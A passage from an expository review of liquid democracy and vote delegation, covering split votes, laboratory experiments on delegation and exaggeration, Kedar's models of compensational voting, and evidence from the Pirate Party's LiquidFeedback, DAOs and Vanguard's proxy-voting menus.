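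A 2025 review, *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, suggests that liquid democracy may be less accurate than both direct voting and representative democracy. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* adds a stricter test for cases where voters share a public signal. It measures the gain for each value of the signal as well as on average, because a good average could hide a loss when the signal is misleading.

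### Splitting a vote

Followers can also limit concentration by dividing their vote among several proxies. Zhang and Grossi (2022) show in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* that splitting votes makes it possible to identify the delegations that maximize the group's accuracy.

The earlier group has an expert who is right 80% of the time and four people who are each right 65% of the time.

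| Delegation to the expert | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| None | 81.1% |
| One person delegates a whole vote | 82.1% |
| All four delegate a fifth of their vote | 82.4% |
| All four delegate their whole vote | 80.0% |

With split votes, the expert has a weight of 1.8 and each of the other four voters has 0.8. The expert wins unless all four others disagree, so everyone's judgement counts, but the expert's has more influence.

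But each follower may still prefer to delegate a whole vote. If followers care only about how often their own vote is right, all four delegate their whole votes to the expert, and accuracy falls to 80%. Zhang and Grossi find that when people maximise their own accuracy, equilibria with split votes can be as bad as those with whole votes, though never worse. Bloembergen and colleagues show that, with whole votes, the average accuracy in the worst equilibrium can be anywhere from 0.5 below to 0.5 above that of direct voting.

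*Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (Bersetche, 2022) describes a system in which voters can keep part of their vote and divide the rest among several representatives. The system penalizes long chains of delegation, which allows it to have equilibria.

### Control of the delegation network

Someone who wants to change a decision can target the links in a chain instead of the final voters. If D persuades B to delegate to D instead of C, A's vote moves too, and the outcome in the union falls from 9 to 0. A never agreed to the change and may not notice it. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* cites work by Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues on how changes to delegations can alter an election's result.

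A person might also want voting power for its own sake, before knowing which issues will come up. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* studies control over how many votes a voter holds, rather than over who wins.

Measuring that power is difficult when people can suspend their delegations. Suppose A and B each vote directly on half of all issues, independently of each other, and C always votes. C casts B's vote on half of the issues but A's on a quarter, because A's vote reaches C only when neither A nor B votes. C's weight is 3 when both delegate, but it averages 1.75 across all issues. *Power in Liquid Democracy* studies measures that discount longer chains in a similar way, including PageRank, which was designed to rank web pages.

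*Resilient Liquid Democracy* also criticises ranked back-ups, split votes and discounts for long chains because all three assume that delegation choices are visible while the network is forming. A can then see that B has delegated to C, but D can also see that persuading B would move two votes.

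## Laboratory experiments on delegation and exaggeration

The theorems show which choices serve a voter best, but people may not recognise those choices or may not want to make them. In a laboratory, researchers can give each participant a position, or tell them how reliable their information is, and pay them according to the group's decision. The researchers then know the best choice and can compare it with what people do.

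Simulations of delegation have to rely on assumptions about how voters choose proxies. *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, for example, uses data from a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where voters did not delegate. Its simulation needs a figure for how strongly people favour proxies who are already popular, which nobody has measured in a delegation network.

### Delegating to an expert

Victoria Mooers, Joseph Campbell, Alessandra Casella, Lucas de Lara and Dilip Ravindran tested delegation in two experiments. They first circulated the work as *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* and revised it in June 2026 as *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*. Everyone in a group wanted the right answer to a question with two possible answers, so participants had a reason to look for a better-informed proxy but not a like-minded one.

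In the first experiment, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Participants each received a message naming one of the colours and were told the chance that it was right. That chance was 70% for experts and a random figure between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Non-experts could vote or delegate, and each delegated vote went to a randomly chosen expert. In other rounds or sessions, they could vote or abstain.

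The 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, each played 40 rounds in groups of five with one expert or groups of 15 with three. Half of them played a second version of the experiment, which also recorded how people who delegated or abstained would have voted.

The table shows the best equilibrium in each case.

| Group | Alternative to voting | Share of non-experts who should use it | Chance that the group is right | The same chance if everyone votes |
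|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | Delegating | 21.5% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 people, 1 expert | Abstaining | 40% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| 15 people, 3 experts | Delegating | 16% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| 15 people, 3 experts | Abstaining | 40% | 84.9% | 83.2% |

People should delegate only if their message is barely more reliable than a coin toss, with less than about a 54% chance of being right in the small groups or 53% in the large ones.

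Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as predicted, but abstained about as often as predicted. Many delegated even when their information was almost as good as an expert's. Among non-experts whose message was at least 65% accurate, 37% delegated in the small groups and 27% in the large ones, while only 9% and 13% abstained.

### How too much delegation loses information

Each delegation gives the expert's message one more vote and discards the delegator's own message. As in the earlier example of an expert and four other voters, two delegations are enough for the expert to decide alone. The following figures were calculated for the small groups in the first experiment, assuming that only people below a certain accuracy delegate.

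| Share of non-experts who delegate | Chance that the expert decides alone | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.7% |
| 21.5% (as predicted) | 20% | 73.1% |
| 43% (twice the prediction) | 58% | 72.3% |
| 64.5% (three times the prediction) | 87% | 70.9% |
| All | 100% | 70.0% |

Delegation still helps the group slightly at twice the predicted rate, but at three times the predicted rate the group would do better if everyone voted. The participants lost more information than these figures account for, because people with accurate messages delegated too.

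Groups were right less often with delegation than under universal voting in three of four comparisons, which covered both group sizes and both versions of the experiment. With abstention, they were right at least as often as under universal voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because the rules usually led to the same decision.

Mooers and colleagues simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling the participants' recorded choices, and looked only at decisions on which the rules disagreed. On those decisions, universal voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments with small groups and 67% of those with large groups. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% of those with small groups and 31% of those with large groups.

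The case against delegation in small groups is weaker than it looks from the 70% figure, which is the average of 85% in the first version of the experiment and 55%, close to an even split, in the second.

### The same choice without known probabilities

Participants who see "55%" for themselves and "70%" for an expert may delegate because the numbers are so easy to compare, so Mooers and colleagues removed them in their second experiment. They recruited 550 people online and showed each of them 300 moving dots for one second at a time. A few of the dots, 3% or 5%, moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants judged the direction and then chose whether to vote. Half could delegate instead of voting, and the other half could abstain. The experts were the top fifth of participants by recent results.

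This experiment has no predicted rate of delegation, because participants did not know how accurate they or the others were. But delegation was again more common than abstention, by 60% in groups of 15 and by more than 100% in groups of five.

The table shows how often universal voting did better in simulations like the earlier ones, again counting only decisions on which the rules disagreed.

| Group size | Universal voting beats delegation | Universal voting beats abstention |
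|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

The last row rests on a single group for each rule.

Participants judged their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts' accuracy. In the easier version of the task, they thought the experts were right 71% of the time, when the true figure was 63%. People who rated the experts more highly delegated or abstained more, but these beliefs do not explain why delegation was so much more common than abstention.

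Mooers and colleagues suspect that people deciding whether to delegate compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too, whereas people deciding whether to abstain think about who else will vote. Consistent with this idea, participants in the first experiment hardly reacted to learning how many others had delegated in the previous round.

These experiments favoured delegation in some ways, since the experts were better informed and everyone knew it. But delegating saved no effort, because voting took none, and participants could not choose which expert received their vote. In the experiments by Berinsky and colleagues, people who knew each other chose their own delegates for general-knowledge questions. According to Mooers and colleagues, delegation did not make those groups significantly more accurate than universal voting either, though the sample was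 small.

Delegation would not necessarily look better if voters had conflicting interests. Mooers and colleagues analyse an example with one expert and two other voters, each of whom may or may not share the expert's interests. Delegation helps a voter who shares those interests, but it hurts a voter who does not if the other voter delegates. When voters delegate or abstain only if they agree with the expert, the two effects cancel out, and delegation and abstention serve voters equally well on average.

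### Exaggeration under averaging

Experiments on exaggeration involve conflicting interests. In *Mean voting rule and strategical behavior*, Marchese and Montefiori (2005) tested how much people exaggerate, because theories disagreed about it. Participants voted on the quantity of a public good, which was set at the average of their votes.

De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested the prediction that nearly everyone votes for an extreme. They divided 168 students in Milan into groups of 21. Each student received a position from 0 to 20 and chose a number in the same range. The outcome was the average of the group's numbers, and each student earned 20 points minus the distance between the outcome and their position. The instructions did not mention voting or parties.

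The task resembles choosing a proxy when there is one at every point on the scale, including the follower's own. In half of the sessions, students knew that exactly one of them held each whole-number position from 0 to 20. In equilibrium, everyone below 10 names 0, everyone above 10 names 20, and the student at 10 names 10.

The truthful and strategic answers are the same for students at 0, 10 and 20. The other students in these sessions named the predicted extreme 44% of the time and their own position only 9% of the time. Otherwise, they tended to name numbers on their own side of 10. About a third of the students never named their own position. Behaviour was similar in the other sessions, where students did not know how positions were distributed. Students exaggerated more as they gained experience and saw the results of earlier rounds.

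Students near the centre named the extreme 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those near the ends. Those near the centre have more trouble telling which side of the outcome they are on.

The rewards for exaggerating were small. If a student at 2 named 0 instead of 2, the average fell by 2/21, which almost certainly earned the student about 0.1 points. If a student at 9 named 0, the average fell by 9/21, or about 0.43, but this helped only if the outcome would otherwise have been high enough. Many students exaggerated even for these small gains, though larger stakes might have led more of them to work out the best choice.

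In a group with one student at each position, the average would be 10 both in equilibrium and if everyone told the truth, so it cannot show whether the group reached equilibrium. Judging by individual choices, the groups moved towards equilibrium but did not reach it over the experiment as a whole.

De Sinopoli and colleagues also describe experiments with parties and coalitions. In one, Blais and colleagues found that voters were less likely to support their favourite party when they could see the results of earlier elections. In another, Meffert and Gschwend found that voters often relied on rules of thumb instead of voting strategically, depending on how complex the decision was.

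### Averaging and the median compared

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) compared the two rules directly. Groups of five divided a fixed budget among three public projects, and each participant's reward depended on how far the result was from the favourite division the researchers had assigned them. One rule averaged the proposals. The other took the median proposal for each project, then scaled the three amounts proportionally to add up to the budget.

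Under averaging, participants made extreme proposals when the best strategy was easy to see. Puppe and Rollmann note that this agrees with earlier experiments on a single scale, including Marchese and Montefiori's. Fewer participants found the best strategy when it was harder to work out. It can be harder with three projects because a person may want more than the average for one project and less for another.

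Participants told the truth more often under the median rule than under averaging, but less often than Puppe and Rollmann had expected. In two of the four sets of preferences they used, one person was in the middle on every project, and telling the truth was an obvious equilibrium. That person usually told the truth. The others often did not. They could not gain by lying under the median rule, but many of their false proposals did them no harm either, because the truth would have led to the same outcome.

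The scaling step can reward lying because it links the projects. In one of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, a voter wants to divide a budget of 100 as 20, 20 and 60. If everyone is truthful, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If this voter proposes 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to exactly 20, 20 and 60. In the other two sets of preferences used in the experiment, one person had such an opportunity, but no participant managed to exploit it.

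Groups as a whole were better off under the median rule, whether or not participants knew each other's preferences. The most obvious equilibria of the two rules divide the budget the same way, so when participants knew each other's preferences, the difference came from how they responded to each rule.

None of these experiments directly tests Bielous and Meir's theorem that followers do best with the nearest proxy under the median rule. A direct test would have followers choose among a few proxies at known points on a line, with the weighted median as the outcome. The false proposals in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment suggest that some followers would choose a more distant proxy when the choice made no difference to the outcome. If many followers did this at once and in the same direction, together they could change the outcome to one they liked less. No proxy in these experiments could change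 their declared position to attract followers, so the experiments do not show whether real proxies would moderate their positions under the median rule.

### A vote over real money

Exaggeration was much less common when students voted on projects they knew. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, asked students in Karlsruhe to divide real money between a student bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Some voted under the averaging rule and others under the median rule. Puppe and Rollmann expected higher turnout under averaging, where every vote can move the result, but found no significant difference.

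They report far less strategic voting than in laboratory experiments. One possible reason is that these students had no practice rounds in which to discover the benefits of exaggerating, whereas the students in Milan voted 25 times and exaggerated more over time. Exaggeration is also harder to identify outside the laboratory, because a student who gives everything to the garden may sincerely prefer that allocation.

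## Whether voters in parliamentary elections choose the nearest party

Elections under proportional representation are an indirect test of the theory of delegation, on a much larger scale than laboratory experiments. A party resembles a proxy whose weight is its share of the seats, and its voters resemble followers. If parties have to compromise on policy, some voters may do better by voting for a more distant party, as followers can by choosing a more distant proxy under averaging. But no written rule determines how seats translate into policy, so researchers have to make assumptions about what voters expect.

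Most voters choose the nearest party. *Conditions of proximity and directional voting* (Tiemann 2022) used surveys from more than 50 countries in which people placed themselves and the parties on a left–right scale. The figures imply that about 60% voted for the party they had placed nearest to themselves. Many of the others may have had reasons unrelated to policy, such as liking a leader, so the figures don't show how many passed over the nearest party because they expected a compromise.

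### Distance and pull

Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, models voters who want a party that shares their views but also want to move policy towards their own position. Let v be the voter's position and pⱼ the position of party j. A voter who cares only about distance gives party j the score

−(v − pⱼ)².

A voter who cares about policy has to predict it. Kedar assumes that voters expect policy, P, to follow the averaging rule, with each party weighted by its influence. The voter then imagines what policy would be without party j. This is P₋ⱼ, the weighted average of the other parties' positions. The party's pull on policy is worth

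(v − P₋ⱼ)² − (v − P)²,

which is positive if the party brings policy closer to the voter. Kedar calls choosing a party for its pull "compensational" voting, because the voter compensates for the compromises that will dilute their vote. The two motives combine into

−β(v − pⱼ)² + (1 − β)[(v − P₋ⱼ)² − (v − P)²].

If β is 1, only distance matters, and if β is 0, only pull matters. The full model also accounts for how much voters care about policy and for background characteristics such as age and union membership.

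Suppose parties at 2, 5 and 9 have 30%, 30% and 40% of the influence, so policy is 5.7. The table shows the scores a voter at 4 gives each party. The two values of β are Kedar's estimates for the Netherlands and Britain when influence is measured by seats.

| Party's position | Score for distance | Policy without the party | Score for pull | Combined score, β = 0.543 | Combined score, β = 0.833 |
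|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 7.29 | 7.91 | 1.44 | −2.01 |
| 5 | −1 | 6.00 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.65 |
| 9 | −25 | 3.50 | −2.64 | −14.78 | −21.27 |

The party at 5 is nearest to the voter, but the party at 2 does more to keep the policy position low. The voter chooses the party at 2 if β is below about 0.69.

A voter who cares only about pull wants a party to take the position that brings policy exactly to v, which is not always the most extreme position possible. In this example, the party at 2 would have to move to about −3.7, which is off the scale. If β is 0.543, the voter would want that party at about 3.5, only slightly to the voter's left.

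Kedar's formula measures the effect of removing a whole party, while a strategic follower considers the effect of moving one vote. These two measures can favor different parties. If the parties at 2, 5 and 9 had 5%, 45% and 50% of the influence, the party at 5 would have by far the highest score for pull because of its size. But policy would be 6.85, and under averaging, moving one vote from the party at 5 to the party at 2 would bring policy closer to a voter at 4. Kedar's estimates therefore show whether voters value what a party contributes to policy, but not whether they make the best use of a single vote.

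### Kedar's estimates for four countries

If voters care about policy, β should be lower where parties share power. Kedar used election surveys to compare Britain (1987) and Canada (1997), where one party usually governs alone, with Norway (1989) and the Netherlands (1998), where parties usually have to bargain. Each analysis had between 429 and 1,716 respondents and used each respondent's own placement of the parties.

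Kedar measured a party's influence in three ways: its share of seats, its share of votes, and an average that gave its share of seats three times the weight of its share of government ministries. The table shows the estimates of β, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure of influence | Netherlands | Norway | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 0.54 (0.51–0.57) | 0.67 (0.56–0.77) | 0.77 (0.66–0.85) | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) |
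| Votes | 0.54 (0.51–0.57) | 0.65 (0.54–0.74) | 0.61 (0.53–0.69) | 0.73 (0.61–0.83) |
| Seats and ministries | 0.60 (0.57–0.63) | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.85 (0.76–0.92) |

If the parties were the same in every country, the seat-based estimates imply that the voter at 4 would choose the party at 2 in the Netherlands and Norway but the party at 5 in Canada and Britain.

British voters were used to governments that could carry out their programme almost unchanged, while Norwegians were used to coalitions and minority governments. As Kedar predicted, Norway's estimate is lower than Britain's on all three measures, but the confidence intervals overlap each time. The intervals for Britain and the Netherlands never overlap, so the contrast between those two countries is clearer.

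Adding pull to the model improved its fit in all four countries, including Britain. Kedar suggests that British opposition parties still influence policy by shaping public debate. Alternatively, the measure of pull may also reflect other reasons for supporting a more distant party.

The pattern held in most of Kedar's checks, but it disappeared when each party's position was the average of all respondents' placements. Kedar argues that the average is the wrong measure because voters act on their own view of where a party stands. This is reasonable, but the result then depends on voters' perceptions, and liking a party may affect where a voter places it.

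### Tests in more countries

Four countries are too few to separate the effect of power sharing from the effects of other differences between them. In *How Diffusion of Power in Parliaments Affects Voter Choice*, also published in 2005, Kedar extended the analysis to 14 parliamentary democracies. Voters were more likely to support parties whose positions differed from their own in countries whose institutions spread power more widely among parties.

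Kedar (2009) applied the same idea to presidential and federal systems in the book *Voting for Policy, Not Parties*. The federal evidence comes from Germany, where studies that Kedar cites found that the chancellor's party systematically loses seats in later state elections, even after allowing for differences in turnout. Voters may be using state elections to balance the federal government, although the economy and party loyalties explain some of the losses.

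Plescia and Zucchini (2021), in *Government alternation and proximity voting*, argue that compromise matters to voters only if the election could change the government. They assume that every governing party can veto a change in policy. In their example, parties stand at 2, 4 and 8, and current policy is 3. If the parties at 2 and 4 are 90% likely to keep governing together, expected policy is between 3.1 and 3.2 whichever party a person votes for. If the parties at 4 and 8 are 90% likely to take over, expected policy is 3.9 if the person votes for the party at 4 and 4.8 if they vote for the party at 8. A voter at 5 then has a reason to vote for the party at 8, even though the party at 4 is much nearer.

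They tested this with surveys from 91 elections in 28 countries. For each election, they estimated how strongly a party's closeness to a voter affected the vote, and used a model of coalition formation to predict how likely the government was to change. The estimated weight of closeness was 0.107 lower when a change of government was certain than when there was no chance of one. For comparison, that weight was between 0.14 and 0.22 in four Australian elections.

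In pre-election surveys from Austria and Germany in 2013, respondents said how likely they thought the existing coalition was to continue. In Germany, the weight of a party's closeness in vote choice was 0.208 among people who thought a change of government very unlikely and 0.029 among those who thought it very likely. In Austria, the corresponding weights were 0.202 and slightly below zero.

Two other results from the 91 elections do not fit a simple version of Kedar's theory. Closeness mattered more under proportional representation, and whether a coalition was likely to govern made no significant difference. But Plescia and Zucchini measured the weight of distance alone, while β compares distance with pull. Proportional representation can also encourage people to vote for the nearest party, because a small party is more likely to win seats. Kedar (2012), in *Voter Choice And Parliamentary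 Politics*, notes that each step from votes to policy creates its own incentives, and dividing the seats is only one step.

Differences in ballots also complicate comparisons between countries. Riera and Cantú (2022), in *Electoral systems and ideological voting*, analysed 164 elections and found that under proportional representation, parties' left–right positions matter more where voters have little or no say over the order of a party's candidates. Where voters choose individual candidates, the candidates' personal qualities matter more. A country could therefore have less nearest-party voting for reasons unrelated to compromise.

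### What voters expect from coalitions

To vote for policy, people need some idea of which parties will govern and how much influence each will have. In *Can (and do) Voters Use Simple Mental Models to Forecast Cabinet Composition?*, Fortunato, Lee and Stevenson (2026) showed more than 20,000 people in ten European countries imaginary parliaments, with party sizes and positions chosen at random, and asked them to predict the government. As many as 41% of the predictions matched three simple rules: the largest party provides the prime minister, the coalition is large enough to win, and its members have compatible views. Many people can therefore make sensible forecasts without knowing a country's past coalitions or hearing from its politicians, but many others do not seem to use these rules.

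*Coalition Policy Perceptions* (Bowler, Gschwend and Indridason 2020) studied surveys from Austria, Germany and Sweden in which people placed both parties and possible coalitions on a left–right scale. Respondents expected larger parties to have more influence, but they gave small coalition partners more than their size would justify. Kedar's main measure instead assumes that influence matches size. Respondents' expectations were fairly stable. When Swedish respondents placed the same coalition again four months later, about 85% of their answers were within one point of their first.

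Kedar measures parties' influence by their seats, which understates how much influence voters think small parties have if voters see them as more influential than their seats suggest. The estimate of β could then be wrong even if the rest of the model were right.

### Other reasons to choose a distant party

A voter may also choose a more extreme party without thinking about compromise. According to directional theory, people see an issue as having two sides and prefer parties that take their side strongly. If n is the neutral point, a party's score is

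(v − n)(pⱼ − n).

For the voter at 4, with a neutral point of 5, the parties at 2, 5 and 9 score 3, 0 and −4. The theory therefore predicts a vote for the party at 2, as pull does. Its supporters add that voters reject parties they consider too extreme.

The two explanations predict different votes when another party moves. If the party at 9 moved to 0 and kept its 40% of the influence, policy would fall to 2.1, and the voter at 4 would now want to raise it. Based only on pull on policy, the party at 5 would be the voter's best choice, while directional theory would still predict a vote for a party on the left.

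Directional and nearest-party voting are also hard to tell apart. Tiemann found that about three quarters of voters chose a party that at least one of the two theories predicted. Of these voters, 43% chose a party that both theories predicted, 36% chose one that only the nearest-party theory predicted, and 21% chose one that only directional theory predicted. Voters with less education and political knowledge were more likely to follow the directional pattern. Kedar found that better-educated Dutch voters gave more weight to pull, so education helps somewhat to distinguish directional voting from voting for pull. But Tiemann did not test pull, so some of the apparently directional voters may have been trying to balance other parties.

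In *The role of policy extremity in issue voting*, Goldberg and Lefevere surveyed 7,323 voters in ten countries at the 2019 European Parliament elections. They found that people with extreme views on an issue were more likely than moderates to vote for a party close to them on it. The averaging model predicts a similar pattern, since the most extreme party is often also the nearest for people at the ends of the scale. But Goldberg and Lefevere suggest the pattern arises because parties near the centre are harder to tell apart and moderates may know less about them. *Too Far Out to Care?* argues that extreme voters respond less to possible coalitions because they ignore the benefits offered by distant parties.

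Errors in the survey answers can hide voters who pass over the nearest party. People who like a party for other reasons may place it closer to themselves than it really is, or adopt its positions as their own, and either makes them look like nearest-party voters. Kedar points out that misplacing a favoured party works against the theory, because it raises β. It could still distort the comparison between countries if it were more common in some than in others. Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, explain that using the average of everyone's placements has the opposite effect, making distance seem less important, because it replaces the distances that voters perceive with less accurate ones.

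Signals from parties about future coalitions may also change votes. In *Weighting Parties and Coalitions*, Gschwend, Meffert and Stoetzer found through survey experiments in two countries that such signals changed how much weight voters gave to coalitions compared with parties. Bahnsen, Stoetzer and Gschwend (2025) found that people were less likely to support a party when they were unsure which coalition it would join, even if the coalitions were equally attractive on average. A voter might choose a party other than the nearest one to avoid this uncertainty, even if that party would have no more influence on policy.

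### Designs that can separate the explanations

Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers choose the candidates' positions. Tomz and Van Houweling asked a representative sample of Americans about health care, then offered each person a choice of candidates for which the theories predicted different answers. About 58% behaved as if they wanted the nearest candidate, and 15% followed the directional pattern. The remaining 28% seemed to expect policy to end up between the candidate's position and existing policy. Someone who wanted spending to rise by 5% might therefore choose a candidate who promised a larger rise.

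Ordinary surveys contain few tests that separate nearest-party voting from directional voting. Tomz and Van Houweling found that only two of 196 combinations of positions on the main American election survey's seven-point scales clearly did so. In their own experiment, people chose between two candidates, given a current policy. The results show that many voters allow for compromise, but not how they would balance several parties in a parliament.

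A closer test of Kedar's theory would keep the voter and the nearest party in place and move the other parties, as in the example where the party at 9 moves to 0. Randomly varying the coalition signals would show whether voters also respond to them. Surveys can help by asking each person what they expect, so that researchers don't have to assume everyone in a country expects the same. In *Compensational Voting and Perceptions of Power Sharing and Compromise among Voters*, Angelova, Müller and Bäck asked people in 12 European countries what they expected the parties' vote shares, the next government and its policy to be.

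### Parties compared with proxies

Even a perfect test of party choice would not show how people choose proxies when they know the counting rule. If the shares in the first example were voting weights under the median rule, the outcome would be 5, because the party at 2 has 30% of the weight and the parties at 2 and 5 together have 60%. The voter at 4 would then have no reason to leave the party at 5. A voter who supports the party at 2 in a parliamentary election may be responding sensibly to the bargaining they expect, and might choose the nearest proxy under the median rule.

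Voters also have to choose from the parties on the ballot. If anyone can be a proxy, a voter who finds no party close enough might find a proxy with almost the same position, or vote directly. The wider choice of proxies could make nearest-proxy voting more common, but under averaging it could also give strategic followers more extreme proxies to choose from.

A vote for a party also normally lasts until the next election, so voters have to guess which coalition will form and what it will do over several years. Followers who can withdraw their votes could instead wait to see how proxies behave, then switch to a more distant one for a particular decision. Election surveys cannot show how many would do this.

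## What delegation systems in use have shown

Delegation systems in use record details that election surveys lack, such as who delegated to whom and how the proxy then voted. Researchers have studied these records for a German political party, for organisations that govern software on blockchains, and for index funds that let investors choose how the fund votes their shares.

### LiquidFeedback in the German Pirate Party

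The German Pirate Party used the online platform LiquidFeedback to poll its members on proposals. Members could delegate their vote on everything, on one subject area or on a single issue, and proxies could pass on the votes they received. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013. The records cover 13,836 registered users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, and 14,964 delegations.

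Most voters held no delegated votes, while a few held many. Only 38 people ever had more than 100 delegations, and the inequality grew over time. Mutual delegation became rarer, and more votes went to prominent members who did not delegate back. Members began to question whether the platform was democratic, and many stopped using it.

Before delegating, followers had voted the same way as their proxies 61% of the time, only slightly more than the 51% for two random voters. If that rate continued, a proxy would vote against the follower's own view on almost two proposals in five. Kling and colleagues conclude that shared political views were not the main reason for delegating.

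This is evidence against a strict nearest-proxy rule, but a direct test would compare the chosen proxy with the others available to the follower. Some followers may also have wanted a proxy who understood the issues better than they did, as in Green-Armytage's model, and so expected some disagreement.

In the Pirate Party, proxies who held many votes sided with the majority of direct voters more often than other people did. Cohensius and colleagues' model of many yes/no issues predicts something similar, because followers in it favour proxies who rarely dissent. But the Pirate Party's proxies may have changed after they gained votes. Before members received many delegations, they approved proposals about as often as anyone else, and they became more likely to approve afterwards. Kling and colleagues' fitted curve gives an approval rate of 69% for a voter with a weight of 1 and 76% for one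 with a weight of 100. They suspect social pressure, since proposals typically needed two thirds of the vote and a powerful proxy's "no" could defeat one.

Kling and colleagues also found that when proxies could have decided a vote, they reversed the result that the other votes would have produced about a third of the time, on average. They see this as responsible restraint. A simpler explanation is that members tended to agree about which proposals were good, so powerful proxies seldom wanted a different result. The study's comparison of models supports this explanation, because models in which members share a view of each proposal predicted power better than models in which members judge independently.

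Without the delegated votes, 84.9% of the results would have been the same. This calculation removes the followers' votes rather than estimating how followers would have voted themselves, so it can't show whether delegation brought decisions closer to what all the members wanted.

### Token holders and their proxies

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members hold digital tokens and vote on changes to its software and on spending from a shared treasury. Members usually have one vote per token. They can delegate these votes to a proxy while keeping the tokens, and take the votes back at any time.

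*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) calls vote delegation in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) liquid democracy. However, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that proxies in current DAOs cannot pass on the votes they receive, so each vote can be delegated only once, as in the simpler theory.

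Hall and Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. In a summary of the study, Hall reports that members delegated only about 17% of the voting power and that proxies voted on an average of 33% of proposals. This average counts every proxy with at least one follower, so it doesn't show how often the largest proxies voted. Hall advises the summary's publisher, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in DAOs.

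More active proxies received more tokens, which suggests that holders pay some attention to what proxies do, though proxies may also vote more once they have followers to answer to. Holders who delegated had voted more often than others. In the Pirate Party, too, people who had delegated at least once cast a median of 42 votes, compared with 8 for all voters. In both cases, delegation appealed most to people who already took part, although designers often intend it for those who don't. Hall and Miyazaki estimate that delegation and voting both rose significantly when a DAO built a website for choosing proxies.

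Pahari and colleagues give newer figures, from September 2025, for 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power, so ownership accounts for much of the concentration. Delegation often increased it. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest proxies' share of the voting power exceeded that of the ten largest direct voters by more than 5 percentage points. The gap was 19.5 points at Gitcoin, but it was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, because few holders delegated.

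Among the DAOs in the study, delegation reduced the concentration of voting power only in the 0x Protocol, which was also the only one that let a holder divide votes among several proxies.

Many tokens are never used to vote. In the 36 DAOs that require holders to register before voting, holders had registered an average of only 21% of eligible tokens. Holders often keep their tokens on exchanges or lend them out, and usually cannot vote with them while they do.

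The way a website lists proxies may also concentrate votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that the proxies with the most delegated votes often appear at the top of the list on platforms such as Tally, where token holders look for a proxy. Hall recommends not sorting proxies by the votes they already have, because that order encourages holders to crowd around the same few.

*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) finds evidence that holders at Uniswap, a token exchange governed by a DAO, delegate for three reasons: to spread power, to reward proxies with a good reputation, and to appear decentralised. Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in Uniswap, had delegated tokens to affiliates who voted the same way as the firm. Other holders who chose these affiliates as proxies because they seemed independent may have unknowingly strengthened the firm's control.

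Some token holders give up their votes for money. Four of the DAOs studied by Pahari and colleagues share profits with members who lock up their tokens, for up to four years in three DAOs and up to one year in the fourth. Companies such as Convex lock tokens on members' behalf and give them a tradable substitute. Members keep most of the profits, but the company gets the votes. Convex holds 53% of the voting power in a DAO called Curve, enough to win any simple-majority vote even if its customers disagree with its position.

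### Investors who choose a voting policy

Index funds own large stakes in most listed companies. Some now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, and the fund divides its votes accordingly. In Malenko and Malenko's model, investors either vote themselves or delegate to the manager, whereas a menu lets them delegate to someone else.

Choosing a policy is much like choosing the nearest proxy. Each policy is a published position that covers thousands of votes, and one investor's choice doesn't change it. The table shows the policies that the asset manager Vanguard offers. "ESG" stands for environmental, social and governance issues. The shares come from Vanguard (2026), exclude investors who made no choice, and give more weight to larger investments.

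| Policy | How it votes | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | As the company's directors recommend | 24% | 38% |
| Fund's own policy | As the fund's trustees have decided | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Against ESG proposals unless they directly raise revenue | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | For disclosing and reducing ESG risks | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror | In the same proportions as other shareholders | 1% | 1% |

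The most popular policies hardly differ. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared votes under each policy from 2023 to 2025. Vanguard's own policy and the board-aligned policy differed on about 1% of votes or fewer, so switching between them would rarely have changed an investor's vote. The ESG policy differed from Vanguard's own on 25% to 29% of votes, and on about half or more of shareholders' ESG proposals. The Vanguard and Egan-Jones policies both routinely opposed environmental and social proposals, so an investor who cares only about the climate has little reason to prefer one over the other, but they often differed on executive pay.

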